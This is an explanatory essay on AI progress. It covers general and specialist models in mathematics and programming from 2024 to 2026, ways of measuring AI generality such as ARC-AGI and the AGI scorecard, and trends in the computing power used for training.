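*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialist systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 of 42 points on that year's problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof, which solved three problems, combined a pretrained language model with the learning method of AlphaZero. It treated a proof somewhat like a game, in which each step is a move and the programming language Lean checks whether the move is legal. To give it enough practice, DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini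 model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. DeepMind then trained AlphaProof on each proof that Lean verified, which helped it solve harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

People had to translate the contest problems into formal language before AlphaProof could work on them, and it took up to three days on some. During the contest, it also kept training on variations of the problems that it had generated itself. These methods would be of little use for answering a question about tax law.

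A year later, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Only Google officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). GDN Online reported that OpenAI tried the problems independently and had three former medallists grade the answers.

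Google's model was general-purpose, but it received extra training and guidance. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge that it had additional reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other problem-solving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. The model could also explore several approaches in parallel before answering. The IMO's graders certified its answers but not how Google had produced them. Still, the preparation resembles what a student might get from a good coach, and the model no longer relied on the previous year's specialist systems.

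The research results of 2026 went far beyond school competitions. The first, in May, concerned a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: among n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found a better spacing that gives roughly n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

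This proof is the clearest case of a general model working alone. OpenAI describes the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no added software to search through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes a language model trained for general reasoning. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, but the account of the model's training comes from OpenAI.

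In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allow a smooth flow to break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an "internal OpenAI system", and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports the company's claim that this system involved 10,000 agents. By the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write and check it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which also plays the video game Slay the Spire, thus did the kind of translation into Lean that people had done in 2024.

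Humans played a larger part than a reader might infer from the 88 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI started its agents after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their Codex sessions and, by his account, got no answer. What the proof settles is also disputed. Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the million-dollar Millennium Prize only through a controversial loophole. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result.

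In October, OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one particular line. If it is true, the count of prime numbers stays very close to a known formula. The weaker version only keeps these zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes number theorists who worked through the argument and found a surprising combination of well-known ideas, with no new concepts.

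Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. A general-purpose model and an expert worked together on the proof. Alpöge chose where to search, first in an easier setting and then in one where it seemed two ideas could be combined, and Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

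Success at mathematics is evidence of capability more than of generality. Williams raises the possibility that models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding. Between 2024 and 2026, though, developers stopped needing to build a separate system for mathematics.

### Where specialists win, and for how long

The mathematics results come from different problems in different years, so they can't isolate the effect of specialization. Programming contests allow a closer comparison. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared its general model o1 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-designed procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The procedure generated thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped the similar ones, tested them and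 chose up to 50 to submit.

Specialization helped a lot. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates players much as chess does, o1 was rated 1,673, while the full o1-ioi system, specialized for the olympiad, was rated 2,214. But o3, OpenAI's next general model, reached 2,724 without the special procedure. On the 2024 olympiad problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points under the contest's rules and o3 scored 396, enough for gold. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is the fairer test of specialization because they share a starting model, whereas o3 had much more training, some of it on code. At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI replaced the specialist with general-purpose reasoning models that it hadn't trained for the event, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

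On medical exam questions, the advantage of specializing also lasted about one generation of models. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 per cent on a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from the general-purpose GPT-4, using an elaborate prompting procedure that supplied relevant worked examples. In 2024 they found that o1-preview scored 96 per cent without the procedure, and that adding examples to its prompt tended to worsen its performance. Answering exam questions is very different from treating patients.

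The one-model-per-task approach has lasted longer where the answer isn't text. AlphaFold 2 (2020) predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the sequence of its building blocks and from related sequences in other organisms. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, covers more kinds of molecule but can't hold a conversation. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. A model could train on every web page about proteins and still not learn to place thousands of atoms correctly.

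Weather forecasting is similar. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), a specialist model, was trained on four decades of global weather records. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then repeats the step with its own output, producing a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one processor. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, a physics simulation run on a supercomputer by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. No chatbot was part of the comparison. The Centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025.

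Specialized recommendation systems persist because of practical constraints on speed, data and cost. A video site has to pick a handful of items from millions, for each visitor, in a fraction of a second. In the system YouTube's engineers described in 2016, one network cuts the millions to a few hundred and a second ranks those. The useful data are private logs of what people clicked and watched, which are slightly out of date within a day. Even if a large language model ranked videos better, running it for every page view could cost more than the improvement earns. Meta has instead borrowed the method behind language models. In 2024 it reported a recommender that predicts a user's next action from the sequence of earlier ones, much as GPT-1 predicted the next word. The recommender is a narrow model built with a general method, like AlphaZero's separate models for chess, shogi and Go.

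General models can also use specialists as tools. An agent asked about a protein can send the sequence to AlphaFold and explain the result. The system can then do a task that its language model can't do alone, and that skill will count toward its score on a test of breadth.

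## Tests of breadth, from psychometrics to scorecards for general intelligence

To measure generality, researchers have to decide which tasks count and look at how a system's successes are distributed across them. A high average over many tasks doesn't show that a system is general, because it may do half of them brilliantly and fail the rest.

### Separating generality from capability

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019), Hernandez-Orallo asked whether the AI methods that perform best are also the most general. The question came from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman thought this link was weaker among the most able people. If the same were true of AI, the best systems would tend to be specialists. Hernandez-Orallo tested this on the entries to a 2015 video-game competition and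 on a set of simple programs in artificial worlds. The link didn't weaken among the best performers in either case, but the data didn't clearly show that it strengthened.

Correlations of this kind describe a group of systems, so they can't say how general any one system is. In 2021 Hernandez-Orallo and several co-authors proposed a measure that can. It starts with a curve, ψ(h), which gives the system's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Four quantities follow from it:

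- Capability is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- The average difficulty of the tasks it solves is H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)).
- Generality is 1/S.

If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and no tasks beyond it, H is exactly half of Ψ, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. The spread grows when a system solves hard tasks but fails easier ones.

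Suppose two systems, an all-rounder and a specialist, face puzzles of difficulty 0 to 10. At every level, half the puzzles are about numbers and half are about words. The all-rounder solves everything up to difficulty 4, half the puzzles between 4 and 6, and nothing harder. The specialist solves every number puzzle and no word puzzle, so it solves half the puzzles at every level.

| | All-rounder | Specialist |
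|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 + (0.5 × 2) = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Average difficulty of solved puzzles | 2.6 | 5 |
| Spread | √(5 × 0.2) = 1 | √(5 × 5) = 5 |
| Generality | 1 | 0.2 |

If the test has equally many puzzles at each level, both systems average 50 per cent, and only the spread tells them apart.

The researchers found real cases of this on a test where the task is to continue a sequence of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall. But they were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test, because they solved some hard sequences and missed easy ones that followed a different kind of pattern. The more capable people were usually also more general.

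The measure requires a scale of difficulty. For letter sequences, the researchers could calculate one from the complexity of the rule behind each sequence. Other tasks have several possible scales. When the researchers compared 419 programs that identify species of iris, changing the definition of difficulty changed which program was the most general. No agreed scale covers both tax questions and poems, so the measure is hard to apply to a language model.

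### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill (Chollet, 2019). He argued that developers can raise a program's skill at a known task as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed 4.9 million games to reach its level. A person who plays chess well must have learned it within a lifetime, so skill at chess is evidence of that person's ability to learn other things, but it is much weaker evidence of a program's ability to do so.

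Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, a system rates higher if it can master less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and practice. The exact definition relies on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general. As a practical substitute, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI.

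Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only ideas people have very early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organizers keep some puzzles secret, so memorizing answers doesn't help.

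| Version | What is new | Human results | AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | An average of about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles | 87.5% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, with very heavy computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Several rules interact in one puzzle | An average of about 60%, with at least two people solving every puzzle | Contest winners: 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026 |
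| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Interactive games without instructions | People's play sets the standard for efficiency | Contest winner: 72.56%. GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it |

ARC-AGI-2 showed that a model could solve many of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 without the ability that people use to solve them. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, solved about half of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a medium setting but only about 3 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2, while people did nearly as well on the second set as on the first.

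ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC-AGI as tests of passive reasoning, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to adapt to an unfamiliar environment. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying actions and seeing what happens. It loses points if it needs many more actions than people do.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results that the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December. Four teams passed the grand-prize mark of 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with programs that run offline. The jump from 24 to 91 per cent in a year is remarkable, but contestants build their entries for this contest, and a program that solves only grid puzzles is narrow AI, even if every puzzle is new to it. By Chollet's own argument, developers can also improve a program's skill at ARC by generating large numbers of similar puzzles and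 training it on them.

GPT-6 Astra is better evidence about general-purpose models, because people also use it for mathematics and office work. Its score of 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 came from a run that cost $26,000 and used ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent with a similar set-up. A score for Astra is therefore incomplete without the name of the software used. The standard software gives a fairer comparison between companies' models, while OpenAI's gives a better idea of what a customer could get from a complete system.

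Gary Marcus, who had criticized Gato, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra surpassed human performance on 96 per cent of the levels. In one game, Astra wrote down the length and position of each moving part and what each control did, so it had evidently worked out how the game functioned. Marcus still denied that success on ARC-AGI proves general intelligence, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Outsiders also know little about how the model works and can't tell how much practice on similar games went into its score, which Chollet wanted to hold constant.

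### A scorecard based on intelligence tests

ARC-AGI tests one ability thoroughly. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and co-authors including Marcus and Yoshua Bengio instead tried to cover everything the mind does. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both range of abilities and proficiency.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests now draw on. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. For example, if people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, both tests probably draw on the same ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad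 abilities, and the scorecard leaves out six, mostly physical or sensory ones such as smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues made ten categories from the rest and gave each 10 per cent of the total score.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
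| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what yesterday's conversation was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
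| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond the moment a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Human evaluators do the marking, without a fixed set of questions. For each task description, an evaluator finds the best available test and decides whether the AI system can do the task. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but two evaluators can reach different totals. The marks are also coarse. GPT-5 got its 7 points for reasoning from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for spotting patterns, and none for adapting to a rule it had to infer from feedback alone.

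GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. (Some versions of GPT-4 accepted images, so the scorecard presumably rates the text-only one.) A third of the increase therefore came from handling new kinds of input and output, which is a gain in generality. Scores for storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve.

The zero for memory storage means that GPT-5, unlike a new employee in the first weeks of a job, could not retain what it learned after its training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. Users can get around it by putting whole documents into the model's prompt or connecting it to a search tool. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts take a lot of computing power and fail once a task needs weeks of accumulated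 context, and that searching a database does not replace learning from experience.

The models that improved at Earthborne Rangers over ten playthroughs did so using notes and summaries, so they would presumably now earn some points if notes count as memory. People also keep notes, but they can usually remember a conversation without them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether an ability counts if an AI system shows it only when prompted.

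Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists no scores for models after GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, from early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with suitable software would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. The scorecard has only two measurements, too few to show whether progress is speeding up.

### What an average hides

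Language models tend to be strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, a pattern often called jaggedness. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but scored zero for retaining information from one day to the next. Newer models are uneven too, though a gap between two very strong results is much milder than GPT-5's zero. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks at its release but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

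A plain average conceals this, because a point counts the same whichever ability it comes from. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 per cent overall and still be badly impaired, like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing the average instead. The generalized mean of n scores is

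M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

| Profile | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
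| 57 on all ten abilities | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 30 for memory storage instead of 0 | 60 | 54 | 49 |

A modest memory score would raise GPT-5's plain average by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

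This is a better summary of an uneven profile, but the numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15. Replacing them with one hundredth, which is no less reasonable given how coarse the marks are, would give 39. The measure is also very severe, giving less than 40 per cent to a system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. In support of the lower figures, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than its plain average to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were 10 to 18 per cent. But those percentages measure different things on different scales, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

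Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where differences in difficulty again cause a problem. GPT-5.1 scored 94 per cent on one mathematics contest and 1 per cent on a much harder set of contest problems. The generalized mean treats the 1 per cent as a missing ability, though it only shows the limit of an ability the model has. GPT-5.1's 3.5 per cent on a test of understanding computer screens looks more like a real gap. The 2021 measure of generality would distinguish the two cases if somebody could place all 17 benchmarks on one scale of difficulty.

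### Can any list of tasks stand for everything?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that the whole project is mistaken. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, including one that contains only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads to the outside world.

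Raji and colleagues' examples were GLUE, the collection of language tests on which BERT set a record, and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Researchers treated good results on these benchmarks as progress towards a general understanding of language or vision. But the benchmarks' creators had assembled the tasks largely from what was available, without a theory of what understanding consists of. The objection is about construct validity, psychologists' term for whether a test measures what people use it to make claims about. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, practical tasks such as transcribing speech.

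The scorecard addresses part of this criticism. Its categories come from an established theory, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits it with fixing them in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing favourable tasks. The paper also notes that the scorecard measures coverage of different areas but doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, the ability Chollet wanted to test.

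There is also a difficulty with borrowing the theory. It describes how abilities vary among people, and nearly all people can remember yesterday. Abilities that go together in people may come apart in machines, as memory and mathematics did in GPT-5, so a machine's score on a few tasks says less about the tasks nobody tested. (Scores on different AI benchmarks do correlate, which is a separate piece of evidence.)

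In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI should be evaluated for generality rather than intelligence. They say intelligence tests for AI assume three things: that a system should do many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and that a single real property called intelligence explains success. They accept only the first. As evidence against relying on such tests, they show that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This mismatch shows that the two tests measure different things, but not which is the better guide, since voters may prefer an answer for its style.

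Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. By this definition, the all-rounder and the specialist tie at 50 per cent. They acknowledge this problem and add that evaluators must also look at how success is spread over difficulty. But their formula for spread differs from the 2021 one. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets a spread of 9.1, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets 3.2, so the stronger system counts as less general even though neither has any gaps. The 2021 formula gives both a spread of zero.

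Their proposal also requires someone to decide which tasks belong to the environment and how often each occurs, but there are practical ways to do this. A hospital could list the tasks its staff do in a month and test a model on a sample of them. The result would describe how general the model is within that hospital, which is close to the kind of limited claim that Raji and colleagues would allow.

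### Levels, thresholds and the human yardstick

Some researchers prefer a few broad levels to a precise score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on a five-level scale of generality, from agents for one specific task to general-purpose agents that can move between domains, and rates the complexity of their goals separately. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI combine breadth with performance. Todd explains that an AI system is "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it matches the 90th percentile.

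Levels are easier to use in regulation than a generalized mean, but they still require someone to count tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen threshold. Gato would have looked narrower if the threshold had been stricter than half of the expert's score. The choice of how broadly to define a task is just as arbitrary. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) describe a language model that translates messages on a social network. The model seems more or less general depending on whether its use is called "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next token". They also question whether generality is desirable, since a specialized system is easier to specify and check.

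The release of GPT-6 Astra showed how much judgments about AGI depend on its definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) said that Astra met the definition of early AGI the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, but Marcus disagreed.

Nearly all of these scales measure AI against people, which one of Todd's readers called arbitrary. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and even more with mathematical software, so "human level" depends on the tools and time allowed. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem for machines. The choice of which human abilities to measure can also be disputed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement, because human thought depends heavily on the body. A language model with no body would score 50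 per cent even with full marks in the other four areas, whereas it could reach 100 per cent on the scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Todd's article gives a reason for comparing AI with people anyway. An AI system with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like additional workers, with much larger effects on the economy. Human abilities are therefore the right comparison for testing whether AI can replace people, though the test should also allow people their usual tools. For testing whether models are becoming more general, the tasks people can do are only one of many possible sets. A model that predicts protein structures, ocean currents and crop yields would be broad by most standards but would get hardly any points on the scorecard.

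## Charts of the computing power used in training

Training compute became a popular way to chart AI's progress because capability has no agreed unit, while computation can be counted in operations. An addition or a multiplication is one operation on any machine, so a chart can show a Go program from 2017 and a language model from 2026 on the same axis. However, training compute measures what developers put into a model and not what the model can do.

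### Estimating the compute

For a language model, the estimate needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost. That gives six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

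6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

A training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations would take ten years on a machine doing a million billion operations a second. Many newer models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those parameters count when estimating the number of operations used in training.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they reach in practice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which made these charts popular, used both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers had trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days. With the cards assumed to run at a third of their top speed, the second method gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in the network's design gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

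Neither method works if the developer keeps the details secret, as leading companies now often do. Epoch AI then estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores. On models whose true compute it knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Charts that plot these estimates against benchmark scores are also partly circular, because compute inferred from the scores will naturally be related to them.

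### The trend lines

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between 2012 and 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold rise. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute for the older ones had doubled roughly every two years. It plotted only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it.

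In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and five colleagues, several of them founders of Epoch AI, compiled a larger dataset of 123 milestone systems. They estimated each system's compute from its published details and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. They divided the history into three eras. Compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. The third era began in late 2015, around AlphaGo, when a group of very large models appeared. They fitted a separate line to these models, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries but whose compute doubled only every 10 months. On this reading, OpenAI's line was so steep because it started with ordinary models and ended with an exceptionally large one.

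| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known results with heavy compute | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone systems | 1952–2010 | About 20 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary milestone systems | 2010–2022 | About 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models | 2015–2022 | About 10 months |
| Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* | Notable models of all kinds | 2010–2025 | 5.6 months |
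| Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

The last line corresponds to fivefold growth a year (Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is fourfold to sixfold). In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bigger runs have very probably followed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for another model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

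### An extrapolation that failed

Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. DeepMind published it in October 2017, and 31 months later OpenAI published GPT-3. At one doubling every 3.4 months, training compute would have doubled 9.1 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 560. The largest model of mid-2020 should therefore have used about 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

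GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³ operations, about 1/260 of the amount expected from the trend line and only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov, who extended OpenAI's data in 2021, put the ratio between the two models at 1.5, which makes the shortfall larger. The first model on Epoch AI's list to pass that expected level was Grok-3 in February 2025, nearly five years late.

OpenAI had warned that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, though it also thought it a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon. Others did expect it to stop soon, and *On AI and Compute* reports that the researcher Ben Garfinkel played down the 2018 findings largely for this reason.

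Cost alone would have been enough to slow the growth in training compute. A doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by 11.5 each year. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, as Epoch AI has found for AI chips since 2023, then spending has to grow 7.7-fold a year. OpenAI estimated that the hardware used for the largest runs of the time cost single-digit millions of dollars. At that rate of growth, $5 million becomes $1 trillion in six years. OpenAI gave $1 trillion as the world's total annual spending on hardware and described such limits as far away.

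Some of the early growth also came from a one-time change. Between 2012 and 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight graphics chips, because software for using more was uncommon. Over the next few years they learned to spread one training run over hundreds of chips or more. A company with money can go from eight chips to eight hundred quickly, but the same hundredfold increase from a hundred thousand chips to ten million requires new power stations and chip factories.

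The choice of models also affects the doubling time. From GPT-1, which used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2018, to GPT-6 Astra, the doubling time is just under 4 months. If the line starts instead at AlphaGo Zero, which came eight months before GPT-1, the doubling time is over 8 months. AlphaGo Zero was unusual because it ran its network over a thousand times to choose each move in the games it trained on, whereas a language model's training text already exists. Fitting a line through many models reduces this problem, but somebody still has to decide which models to include.

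Bengio and colleagues calculate that if the current trend of fivefold annual growth continues until 2030, training runs could use about 3,000 times today's compute. Part of that growth has come from longer runs, though, and Epoch AI estimates that training time has been rising by 1.4 times a year. It thinks runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year.

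Even at 3.6-fold a year, the computing power used in the largest training runs is growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs take a growing share of the world's capacity, which can't continue indefinitely.

### The same result with less compute

A year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same strength at Go with an eighth of the training compute, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. On a chart of training compute, this gain in efficiency appears as a decline.

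Recent models with similar capabilities show bigger differences in training compute. Epoch AI's combined capability score is about 147 for Grok 4 and about 146 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released five months later. Their estimated training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, a ratio of about 120. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, the ratio would still be about 12.

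These charts exclude the computation that reasoning models use to answer questions. Reinforcement learning counts as training compute, but it barely affected the totals until 2024. Developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, so tripling the later training would have raised the total by only about 2 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reinforcement-learning methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while later training still costs $2 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI took advantage of this with GPT-5. It could have applied the methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, at a time when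 Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either total and the individual estimates for the two models are too rough to show the difference. But it fits the broader record. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew much faster and didn't always produce the best models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone to follow OpenAI's old pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation.

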